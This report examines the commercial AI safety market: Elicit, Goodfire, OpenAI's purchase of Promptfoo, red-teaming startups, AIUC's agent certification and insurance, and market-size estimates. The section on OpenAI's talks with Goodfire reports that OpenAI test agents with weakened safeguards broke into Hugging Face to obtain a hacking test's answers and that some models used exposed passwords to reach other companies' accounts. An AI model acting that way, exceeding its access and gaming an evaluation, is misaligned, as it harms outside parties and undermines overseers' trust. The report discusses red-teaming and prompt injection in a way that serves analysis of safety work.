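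Elicit is an AI research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. Ought, a nonprofit, built it to work on alignment. *Ought's theory of change* explains that Elicit supervises the reasoning process as well as the outcome. If a researcher asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, a person can check which papers the system chose and what it took from each. Ought thought the same approach would help with more powerful systems, whose final answers people may be unable to judge. Conjecture's cognitive emulation later had a similar aim, but Elicit was offered to a specific group, researchers who already had the tedious job of searching papers for information.

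Ought had depended on a few donors. By July 2022 it had received $5 million from the Future Fund, over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $900,000 from two smaller funders, according to the EA Forum. The Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, stopped making grants when his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. In *AMA Ought*, a 2022 question-and-answer session, the staff said they were experimenting with donations from Elicit's users and might develop more commercial products later.

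Ought (2023) announced in September that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and took a stake in it. Three independent directors decided to sell, with an outside valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. The directors were Owen Cotton-Barratt, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, and Owain Evans, who now advises Apollo.

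Elicit raised $9 million in its seed round, about as much as all the donations on that list combined. Fifty Years, which Apollo calls 50Y, led the round, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*. Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users at the time, including researchers at the drug companies Genentech and Novartis.

Elicit meets Hobbhahn's condition if Ought was right that checkable reasoning makes AI safer. Its customers don't have to believe this, because they are paying for a faster literature review. They will keep preferring checkable steps only while those steps also give them better or more trustworthy answers. If a model that didn't show its steps became clearly more accurate, Elicit would have to choose between serving its customers and pursuing its original purpose.

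Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, and the nonprofit expected to do very little for several years. Ought didn't see this as a loss, because Elicit had become its main way of pursuing its mission. Ought said it might resume its own work if Elicit did well enough to return profits to its investors.

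## OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, investors, buyers and rivals

Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire and also gives away interpretability tools that compete with Goodfire's. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire and now has Goodfire researchers working inside OpenAI. Other safety startups have similar ties to the two labs, which gives the labs a lot of influence over which startups survive and what they sell.

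### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The break-in at Hugging Face was the worst of several incidents in 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in its test systems began communicating with each other in unexpected ways. The agents caused an outage in early July, and later that month they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with safeguards weakened so that the test would show their full abilities. It also found a few cases of its models using exposed passwords or keys to get into accounts on other companies' services.

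OpenAI first sought help from established organisations. It asked CrowdStrike, a large security company, to check its account of what the models had done, and asked METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Over the same summer, according to The Information, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire about a partnership and about buying the company for more than $5 billion.

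The timing suggests that the breaches made OpenAI more interested. A lab that doesn't understand why its agents attacked another company has a use for tools that examine what happens inside a model. But Altman was also interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, so the breaches may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's interest.

Goodfire's tools would have addressed only part of the problem. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe. It had left them off because blocking the agents would have spoiled the test. A monitor that raised an alarm without blocking anything might have caught the break-in without spoiling the test, and OpenAI could have set one up without buying a company.

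The only reported reason for Goodfire's refusal, from Mowshowitz's summary, is that it could be "more valuable" on its own. Because Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, its board could turn down a high price to protect the company's purpose, but it may have expected a higher one later. OpenAI still got some of what it wanted when Goodfire joined its assessment pilot in November.

### Promptfoo joins OpenAI

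OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a company that tests AI applications. Ian Webster started it as a spare-time project while he led a team building language-model products at the chat service Discord. Security scanners at the time couldn't check for prompt injection or for chatbots that promised customers things they had no authority to offer. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's software interacts with an application as a customer or an attacker would. When an attack works, the software analyzes why and tries a harder one. Webster and his co-founder, Michael D'Angelo, raised about $23.4 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Insight Partners.

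OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. The best clue to the price is Promptfoo's $119 million valuation in its 2025 funding round, which Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) takes from the database PitchBook. The price OpenAI discussed with Goodfire was more than 40 times that valuation.

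Promptfoo was popular, but it is hard to tell how many customers paid. OpenAI (2026) said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, trusted Promptfoo's tools. In July 2025 Promptfoo had counted just over 30 on its business platform. Some of the difference may be growth, but many of the other companies were probably using the free version.

OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Promptfoo customers using other labs' models had reason to worry about whether the tool would still serve them. Webster and D'Angelo promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting many providers.

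So far they seem to have kept that promise. As of August 2026, the research firm Sacra still listed Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Cohere among the supported providers. The free version has all the evaluation features and limited red-teaming, and it can run on a customer's own computer. The deal has probably brought Promptfoo new users, because in June OpenAI (2026) began closing its own testing product, Evals, and recommended that customers move their tests to Promptfoo's free tool.

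Critics worry more about what happens later. TinyFish, a software vendor, argued in its newsletter that developers had trusted Promptfoo because it was independent. It pointed out that OpenAI had announced no separation between the free project and Frontier, and that GPT-5 was already the default judge for red-teaming tests. If the invented bank used that judge to compare a model from OpenAI with one from Anthropic, it might give higher scores to answers in a familiar style. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing another judge and checking that judge's ratings against those of the bank's own expert.

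Neglect is harder for a customer to guard against. OpenAI could add tests for its own models first and take longer to add them for other companies' models. Promptfoo's licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it independently, but the project's 248 contributors and large corporate users wouldn't automatically move to the copy.

Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that businesses using several labs' models will often want a tester with no reason to favour any one lab. It names Protect AI, SPLX and Noma as alternatives to Promptfoo. Protect AI now belongs to Palo Alto Networks and SPLX to Zscaler. Both are independent of the labs, although their owners sell their own security products.

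### What a lab gets for its investment

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025. It also runs the Anthology Fund with Menlo Ventures, which led that round. In March 2026 the fund joined a $40 million investment in RunSybil, an automated security-testing startup that also has links to OpenAI. According to Goldman, the round was led by Khosla Ventures, whose founder backed OpenAI in 2019, and one of RunSybil's founders was OpenAI's first security research hire.

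Outsiders can't tell exactly what rights Anthropic received. Goodfire mentioned no board seat or access to information when it announced the Series A. In a typical American venture deal, larger investors receive regular financial statements and can buy into later rounds to keep their percentage of the company. Some also get a board seat or can send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Contracts often let a startup withhold confidential information from an investor that competes with it.

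Even ordinary financial information could be useful to a lab. A budget might show that the startup expects a large contract from a competitor, or that it will run out of money by the summer. A lab that knew this could time an offer to buy the company, or negotiate harder as its customer.

A small stake doesn't usually give an investor the startup's technology or control over its other customers. Anthropic's investment evidently didn't stop Goodfire from negotiating with OpenAI or sending researchers there. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have been paying Anthropic, one of its main competitors, for its stake. A 2% stake, to take an invented figure, would have earned Anthropic about $100 million of a $5 billion price.

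The investment may also have helped Goodfire find customers. Amodei praised interpretability in the Series A announcement, which showed other buyers that a leading lab took the work seriously. The endorsement is less useful with Anthropic's competitors, who may wonder what Goodfire tells its shareholders, including Anthropic.

### Free tools and security products

A lab can afford to give safety tools away because it earns money from its models, and a business that feels safer launching an agent will pay to use those models more. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reads a developer's written policy and judges whether text breaks it. The same month Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model holds test conversations with another and a third model grades the results. A startup selling a basic version of either tool has to persuade customers to pay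 for something they can download for free.

The labs also sell security products. Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February 2026, and OpenAI made Codex Security more widely available on the day it announced the Promptfoo purchase. Both products look for flaws in ordinary program code. They don't filter prompts or test how a model behaves, so they compete with security consultants much more than with guardrail vendors such as Lakera.

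Some customers have already switched to using the labs' models. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) spoke to Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the computing company Modal, which uses the models to replace some of the work of expensive outside consultants. Another founder said that continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive to be worthwhile but no longer is. A third said that many of the flaws these tools repair are in older systems, so Dotan and colleagues suggest that demand might fall once companies have fixed them.

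RunSybil has some protection from the labs' competition because it attacks applications that are already running, whereas Claude Code Security reads the code before launch. This difference may not last. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. So the labs' models can already do some of what RunSybil sells, and a lab could turn that ability into a product.

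OpenAI seems to want a larger share of this market. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Dotan and colleagues also describe businesses moving their security budgets to AI tools and away from older software by companies such as Cisco and SentinelOne. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, so a startup that sells itself to a security company may still compete with the labs.

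The labs' products threaten some startups much more than others:

| What the labs offer | What it could replace | What it mostly leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Free safety classifiers | General filters for harmful text | Very fast filters, and filters tuned to one business |
| Promptfoo, either free or inside Frontier | Routine automated red-teaming | Contests and expert tests of unreleased models |
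| Codex Security and Claude Code Security | Code scanners and some consultants' work | Guardrails and tests of AI behaviour |
| Free interpretability code | Simple monitors for open models | Custom research, such as the Alzheimer's project |

Startups are safest from competition with the labs where the work requires detailed knowledge of a customer or independence from the labs. A lab can build an excellent test for its own model, but outsiders will still want someone else to test the model.

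### When two labs provide 60% of revenue

Suppose a red-teaming startup earns $10 million a year. Two labs pay it $3 million each, and 40 other businesses pay $100,000 each. It spends $12 million a year and has $12 million in the bank. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Revenue | Yearly loss | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs stay | $10 million | $2 million | 6 years |
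| One lab leaves | $7 million | $5 million | 2.4 years |
| Both labs leave | $4 million | $8 million | 1.5 years |

To replace one lab, the startup would need to add 30 business customers, a 75% increase. Otherwise it would need to cut its costs by a quarter to get back to its original loss. Most of those costs are salaries, so it would probably have to lay off some of the testers whose skills attracted the labs.

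Having many customers makes losses more predictable. If each of the 40 businesses has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the startup will lose about eight of them, worth $800,000, and will rarely lose more than 13. If each lab also has a 20% chance of leaving, the startup has a 64% chance of keeping both and a 36% chance of losing at least $3 million.

The labs' decisions to keep or drop a startup may not be independent. If one lab releases a free tool that does the startup's job, the other can use it too. If one lab buys the startup, the other may stop using it rather than show its unreleased models to a competitor.

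Dependence on a lab also weakens the startup long before the lab leaves. Dotan and colleagues put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year, so a $3 million contract is worth less than 40 minutes of the lab's sales. If a lab that size demands a 30% discount, the startup must either give up $900,000, as much as nine business customers pay, or risk the whole contract. It faces the same pressure when its testers find something embarrassing to the lab, because they know that a harsh report could lose them the contract even if the lab never threatens them.

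Other suppliers also depend on the labs for business. One is Mercor, which recruits experts to help train models and is the subject of The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Among the safety startups, Irregular is probably the most exposed, because it has the fewest potential customers outside the labs.

### Staying independent or being bought

A supplier that works for several labs can use what it learns from one to help the others. In Gray Swan's contests, attacks often carried over between models, so a tester that sees only one lab's models would probably miss some of them. Labs also have to trust a tester with unreleased models, which is much easier if no competitor owns it.

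Before the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's AI, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. An independent company could sign a separate contract with each lab and keep each lab's secrets from the other.

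The labs also say they want outside testers to be independent. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI said that independent assessments help confirm its safety claims and protect against blind spots. A team that OpenAI owned might find just as many faults, but its approval would do less to reassure anyone else. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying after the break-in that AI safety won't be solved by "any single company working in secret."

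However, the commercial value of neutrality is small compared with what a lab can pay. Suppose four labs each pay a supplier $3 million a year, and one of them buys it. If the other three leave, the supplier loses $9 million in annual revenue. At eight times revenue, roughly the multiple investors paid for Alice, that revenue is worth $72 million. A lab that can consider spending $5 billion on Goodfire could easily compensate the supplier's shareholders for that loss. The other labs would still lose their tester, and the public would lose an independent source of information, but neither has a vote on the sale. OpenAI has already bought Promptfoo, whose website named teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, according to The Next Web.

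The best argument for selling to a lab is that a team inside one can change the models themselves. A safer model protects everyone who uses it, not only the businesses that buy a guardrail. Insiders can also examine a model during training and look for problems in internal tests, where the Hugging Face incident began. Webster and D'Angelo gave a similar reason for joining OpenAI, saying that work on the models and the systems that run them would let developers catch weaknesses earlier.

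But the lab decides what an acquired team works on. OpenAI's announcement was mostly about making Frontier safer for businesses to use, which is close to what Promptfoo already did. It gave the team no authority to delay a model or publish its findings. If the team discovers that a model behaves badly in training, managers can fix the problem sooner than an outside tester could or decide that the release matters more, and outsiders may never learn which they did.

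A sale therefore makes more sense for a company whose tools help train or monitor models than for one whose main product is trustworthy assessments. Goodfire is hard to classify because it does both. Its assessment pilot gives it some of the access an insider would have while leaving it free to serve other customers. OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are especially relevant to Goodfire because OpenAI has already considered buying it.

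## The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and the sale of certificates and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a California startup, sells certificates for AI agents and arranges insurance for agents that earn them. Many of its customers build agents for other businesses and find that banks and other large companies hesitate to buy their products. A certificate helps AIUC's customers only if those buyers trust AIUC's judgement.

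### From launch to Lloyd's

Rune Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang. Kvist had become Anthropic's first product employee in 2022, Dattani had been METR's chief operating officer, and Wang had started a consumer insurance business. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. Nat Friedman, who also backed Conjecture, led the round. He had wanted to invest in AI insurance since running GitHub, where customers worried about the legal risks of its coding assistant. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* gives a valuation of about $57 million and the legal name Caliber Labs PBC, so AIUC is a public benefit corporation, like Goodfire and Apollo.

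*Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports that startup founders had mixed reactions to the certificate. But in February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first insurance policy based on it, covering failures such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. Lovable, whose users build software by describing what they want, earned its certificate in August. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) says the company's cover comes through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers share risks. The certification firm LRQA also lists UiPath and Intercom as early adopters.

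By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026). The company doesn't appear to have published how many policies it has sold or whether insurers have paid any claims, so outsiders can't check whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

### From a list of controls to a certificate

The company's standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Kvist compares it to SOC 2, a report on a supplier's security controls that business customers often ask for before buying software.

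The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's 2026 *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives an example that fits the invented bank's agent. The agent might pay a refund without authority. The bank therefore restricts it to approved tools, limits its transactions and records every tool call. The bank can also require a person to approve sensitive payments. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The test report lists what went wrong, what the bank fixed and what risk remains, and the bank decides whether to accept that risk. AIUC recommends relying on records of the agent's actions instead of its written reasoning, which may not match how it reached a decision.

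Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. AIUC compares the customer's controls with the requirements and helps fill any gaps. It then tests the agent by attacking it, and the auditor reviews all the evidence. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter.

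The Cognitive Revolution interviewed Kvist and Dattani in November 2025 for *Underwriting Superintelligence*. The interviewer had invested in AIUC's seed round. Kvist agreed that certification costs five to six figures. He said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of tests, and that fixes often cut this rate by 90%. As in Gray Swan's contests, though, an attacker who keeps trying will probably still get through. Asked how AIUC decides when to stop testing, Kvist called it a judgement guided by how much assurance customers will pay for.

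The most disputed requirements concern harm to society, such as whether a product could help someone carry out large cyberattacks. Individual buyers may consider this check excessive, but AIUC included it because one disaster could put customers off the whole industry. Customers who want protection from data leaks therefore also pay for some protection of other people, which few would have bought separately. The amount of protection is less certain because, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

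### A certifier that also sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a security executive, considers this combination the most important concern about the scheme. The customer also picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit, so it could certify a simple agent and leave out a riskier one. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and issued inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

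The founders reply that rating agencies lost little money directly when their ratings proved wrong. AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers pay the claims. Its earnings would depend on the insurers' profit from those policies, so certifying a dangerous AI agent would cost it money.

This is a good answer when the customer buys insurance. But Dattani expects some low-risk products to need only testing, and when AIUC sells a certificate without insurance, it collects the fee without sharing in any later loss. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

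### Working out a premium

An insurer prices the risk that remains after the fixes. For each kind of loss, it multiplies the expected number per year (the frequency) by the average cost (the severity), then adds up the results. If a share *e* of the premium pays for expenses, commission and profit, then

premium = expected yearly loss / (1 − *e*).

Suppose the invented bank insures its agent, *e* is 40%, and the controls needed for certification halve the frequency of losses. (The numbers are invented.)

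| | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks per year, at $2 million each | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Costly errors per year, at $40,000 each | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly premium | $166,667 | $83,333 |

The bank saves about $83,000 a year in premiums, which doesn't cover certification if it costs $100,000 a year. A company that sells agents can justify the cost more easily, because a single contract with a bank may be worth several times that amount. The founder of Tasklet, an agent startup, told the interviewer he would like insurance if only to show it to prospective business customers.

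Winning sales therefore seems to be a stronger reason to get certified than getting cheaper insurance. This weakens the incentive to improve safety, because a buyer who asks only whether an agent is certified gives its developer no reason to do more than pass. A premium that fell with each improvement would give the developer a reason to keep improving. AIUC's policies are supposed to work this way, but neither the company nor its customers appear to have published how much a safer agent reduces the premium.

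### Pricing without a claims history

Car insurers have long records of crashes, but insurers have no comparable records for AI agents, partly because companies often absorb small losses without making a claim, and older records describe much less capable systems. Underestimating how often losses occur can lead an insurer to charge too little. If the bank's chance of a leak before certification were really 8% a year instead of 4%, its expected loss would be $180,000, which is more than the premium.

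Dattani proposes using red-teaming results in place of past claims. ElevenLabs' agents, for example, went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Tests like these can estimate how often an attack succeeds, but not how many attacks an agent will face. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, 100 attacks a year will cause about one loss a decade, while 10,000 will cause about ten a year. Dattani also suggests policies that pay a fixed sum after a defined failure, which makes the size of each payout predictable but not how often the insurer will have to pay.

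Kvist's stronger reply is that a bank that launches an agent without insurance is already gambling on the same unknown numbers, and that insurers are more likely than the bank to estimate them well. AIUC has also asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, which would help build the missing record.

### When customers share a model

An insurer can survive individual losses as long as they don't all happen at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, it will pay about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use agents that run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes them all fail. The average yearly loss is still $10 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $1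 billion, having collected less than $17 million in premiums at the bank's 40% loading.

AIUC acknowledges this danger and, in its submission, recommends tracking how many institutions depend on the same model or platform and reassessing an agent when its model changes. Dattani's other answer is to leave the losses with large, established insurers that cover many other kinds of risk. Those insurers can limit their total exposure to AI, but then they can't sell as much cover. Spreading policies across different models helps only a little, because there are few frontier labs.

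### Exclusions and policy limits

Rosanes (2026) points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies were not built for AI agents. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. Klaimee, a startup that insures agents, claims in its launch pitch on Y Combinator's website that AI exclusions are becoming the default in standard US business liability policies, though it has an interest in saying so. Chubb's *Key questions to ask your insurance broker* (2026) warns that AI incidents are already causing claims on several policies at once and disputes over coverage.

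These exclusions could mean that experienced insurers don't think anyone can price the risk, but Kvist sees an opening for a new product. Older business policies were similarly unclear about computer failures, and after years of lawsuits insurers created separate cyber policies with their own prices. The exclusions should bring customers to AIUC, since some businesses had assumed they were already covered. But AIUC also needs insurers willing to pay claims, and a few large losses could drive them away.

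Even insurers willing to cover AI limit what they will pay. At launch, AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If an agent caused $10 billion of damage, a policy with that limit would pay 0.5% of it. The premium would therefore reflect very little of the danger, so a developer that made such a disaster less likely would save almost nothing on its premium. Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if an AI wiped out humanity, there would be nobody left to sue.

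Kvist draws his answer from the American nuclear power industry. He says the law requires plant operators to carry insurance and makes them liable even for their suppliers' faults, while the government covers damage above $15 billion. Private insurers can't pay for the worst accident, but they still have a reason to inspect the plants and insist on good practice.

This could work for AI where the same control prevents both small and large accidents. Strict limits on what an agent can access probably prevent both, but a filter for wrong refund advice does nothing about a model that deceives its developers. The nuclear system also relies on compulsory insurance, while a frontier lab can decline to buy a policy. AIUC has started with companies that build applications on existing models and hopes to cover larger risks as insurers gain confidence.

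### Armilla and Credo AI

Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025, three months before AIUC's public debut. It is a coverholder at Lloyd's, so it can issue policies on behalf of insurers there. Armilla (2025) calls its cover "affirmative" because the policy explicitly includes AI failures, so the customer doesn't have to hope that an older policy applies. Its insurers include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex, and in January 2026 it raised its limit to $25 million. Armilla tells companies to ask their brokers who decides whether AI caused a loss, because an undefined term could let the insurer decide after a claim. Its policies address the same uncertainty as AIUC's, but Armilla emphasizes a public certificate much less when selling them.

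Credo AI, which Navrina Singh founded in 2020, sells governance software. Companies use it to list their AI systems, match each one to the relevant laws and standards, collect evidence and record who approved what. The invented bank could use these records to prepare for an AIUC-1 audit. The software would help the bank notice that nobody had tested its agent, but someone else would have to run the tests, and Credo AI wouldn't pay if the agent failed. Its natural customers are compliance departments, so it depends on legal requirements more than AIUC does.

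### When the law creates demand

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, creates this kind of demand. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, so the bank's credit model would normally be covered but its customer-service agent generally would not. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets requirements that include risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, providers can assess their own systems, so the Act creates more demand for governance software than for outside auditors. An AIUC-1 certificate alone doesn't satisfy the Act's requirements.

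Most of these duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, a date Klaimee used in its pitch. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. Even as a proposal, the delay gives compliance managers a reason to put off buying.

Delaying a compliance deadline can ruin a small supplier. In an invented example, a company that sells compliance software has $3 million in the bank and spends $300,000 a month. It expects 60 customers to start paying $5,000 a month each at the deadline, just enough to break even. Then the deadline is postponed by 16 months, and 40 of them decide to wait. The supplier now loses $200,000 a month and runs out of money after 15 months, a month before the other 40 have to buy. A richer competitor can survive the delay, and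 one whose product wasn't ready gains time to finish it.

AIUC is less exposed to such delays, because its customers mainly want a certificate to win contracts. It has more at stake in liability rules. It is not yet legally clear who is responsible when an agent breaks into a company, according to Stan, and an insurance policy can settle who pays without determining who was at fault. In the interview, Dattani criticised SB 813, a California proposal to give developers some legal protection if they followed an approved private standard. He argued that companies should bear the risks they create. AIUC also had a commercial reason to object, since a developer with legal protection may still want a certificate but has less need for liability insurance.

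## How large the market is

Published estimates of the market for AI safety tools range from almost nothing to more than $50 billion a year, mainly because they count different products. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), covers AI assurance. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts spending on "securing AI". An earlier Gartner (2026) figure, published in May, is much larger and covers "AI cybersecurity". ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* summarises a forecast by another research firm, Dell'Oro Group, and Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* gives a broad forecast for "AI security".

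| Source | What it covers | Method | Current size | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2024 | AI assurance sold in the UK | Economic analysis of 524 firms | £1.01 billion (2024) | £6.53 billion by 2035 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Software that protects AI systems and controls their use | Forecast of customers' spending | $2.8 billion (2026) | $7.7 billion in 2028 |
| Dell'Oro | Security for AI systems | Market forecast | "Virtually zero" | Nearly $8 billion by 2030 |
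| Gartner, May 2026 | "AI cybersecurity" | Forecast of spending | $51 billion (2026) | $86 billion in 2027 |
| Morningstar, 2026 | Automated defence, agents' identities and cloud protection | Market forecast | None given | $60 billion by 2030 |

The UK figure is gross value added, which is what firms earn minus what they pay other firms for supplies such as cloud computing. This makes it smaller than the amount customers spend. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance, and they contribute £0.36 billion. Another 225 are AI developers, and most of the rest are diversified businesses. The study leaves out nonprofits and universities because they don't sell their services.

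In its forecast, DSIT assumed that the market would keep growing at about 18.5% a year, as it had over the previous five years. Ten months later, the UK government forecast a market of more than £18.8 billion for the same year if Britain removes barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Both forecasts start from £1.01 billion, so they differ only in the assumed growth rate.

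Gartner's larger figure for 2026, $51 billion, is 18 times its smaller one. Tarre (2026) explains in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* that the smaller figure covers tools that protect AI and leaves out security products that only use it. The larger figure apparently includes those products, such as software that uses AI to spot intruders on a network. It therefore overstates the market for a guardrail startup, because most of it is spending on products that such a startup doesn't sell.

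Even the smaller figure is uncertain, since 48% of it is in a category called "other". In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on governance software, the kind Credo AI sells, at $492 million. By August, Gartner's figure for 2026 was $275 million. Gartner may have narrowed its definition, but a startup that based its sales plan on the February figure would have overestimated its market by 79%.

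Some forecasters also benefit from high forecasts. Juniper Ventures, one of Apollo's investors, backs only AI assurance companies, according to DNV, a certification company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. A high forecast would help Juniper raise money and its startups find buyers. The UK government wants to attract investment to British firms, and Gartner sells research to technology vendors, so they aren't neutral either, though they have less at stake in any one forecast.

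### Ten companies counted three ways

The measured size of the market depends on the label used, even for the same set of companies. The table below lists one recent funding round for each of ten companies. LMArena, Noma Security and WitnessAI are mentioned here for the first time. LMArena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and the other two monitor and control the AI that businesses use. "Main" marks the label that best fits a company's business, and "also" marks any other label that fits something it sells.

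| Company | Round | AI safety | AI security | AI assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $150 million | Main | No | No |
| LMArena | $150 million | No | No | Main |
| Alice | $140 million | Also | Main | Also |
| Noma Security | $100 million | No | Main | Also |
| Irregular | $80 million | Main | Also | Also |
| WitnessAI | $58 million | No | Main | No |
| Gray Swan | $40 million | Also | Main | Also |
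| Fiddler | $30 million | No | Main | Also |
| Promptfoo | $18.4 million | No | Main | Also |
| AIUC | $15 million | No | No | Main |
| **Total, main business only** | $781 million | $230 million | $386 million | $165 million |
| **Total, anything that fits** | $781 million | $410 million | $466 million | $573 million |

Only two of the ten funding rounds count as AI safety under a strict definition. The total for assurance changes the most, from the smallest under a strict definition to the largest under a broad one, because nearly every company does some testing. Several of these classifications are debatable. For example, the strict safety total would rise to $370 million if Alice's work for the labs were enough to count safety as its main business.

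Real counts vary in the same way. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, from New Market Pitch, a company that sells market reports, counts seven of these rounds as AI safety. Its list totals about $1.06 billion between January 2025 and March 2026. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* covers the same 15 months but totals $817 million. Only $645 million appears in both lists. The second list leaves out Goodfire and Irregular, the only two companies in the table whose main business is safety, but it includes a company that detects deepfakes and another that manages agents' access to other software.

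Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor* counts $8.5 billion raised by 175 "AI security" companies in 2024 and 2025, using data from Crunchbase, a database of startups. New Market Pitch's first list has $995 million for the same two years.

### Investment, revenue and purchases

People often confuse three measures of this market's size. Investment is what investors put into startups, revenue is what customers pay each year, and acquisition value is the one-time price buyers pay for whole companies. Alice, for example, has raised $280 million and is valued at about $800 million, but its annual recurring revenue, the only one of these figures that measures current customer spending, is almost $100 million.

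| | 2025 | 2026 | Main gap in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in startups | About $690 million | About $650 million by late November | Undisclosed rounds, such as Apollo's |
| Spent by customers | About $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion | Most startups' revenue is undisclosed |
| Paid for startups | At least $690 million | Up to $980 million | Most prices are undisclosed |

The investment figures start from New Market Pitch's first list, which totals $369 million for 2024, $626 million for 2025 and $439 million for early 2026. Adding Goodfire's Series A and AIUC's seed round, which the list omits, brings the 2025 total to about $690 million. Adding this year's rounds for Gray Swan, Alice, Resect AI and Dante Security brings the 2026 total to about $650 million. Alice may not belong in the total, because it also protects social networks, and New Market Pitch counts only companies that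 devote more than 80% of their activity to AI safety. Without Alice, the 2026 total falls to about $510 million. Other rounds since May are surely missing, so it is unclear whether investment has grown this year.

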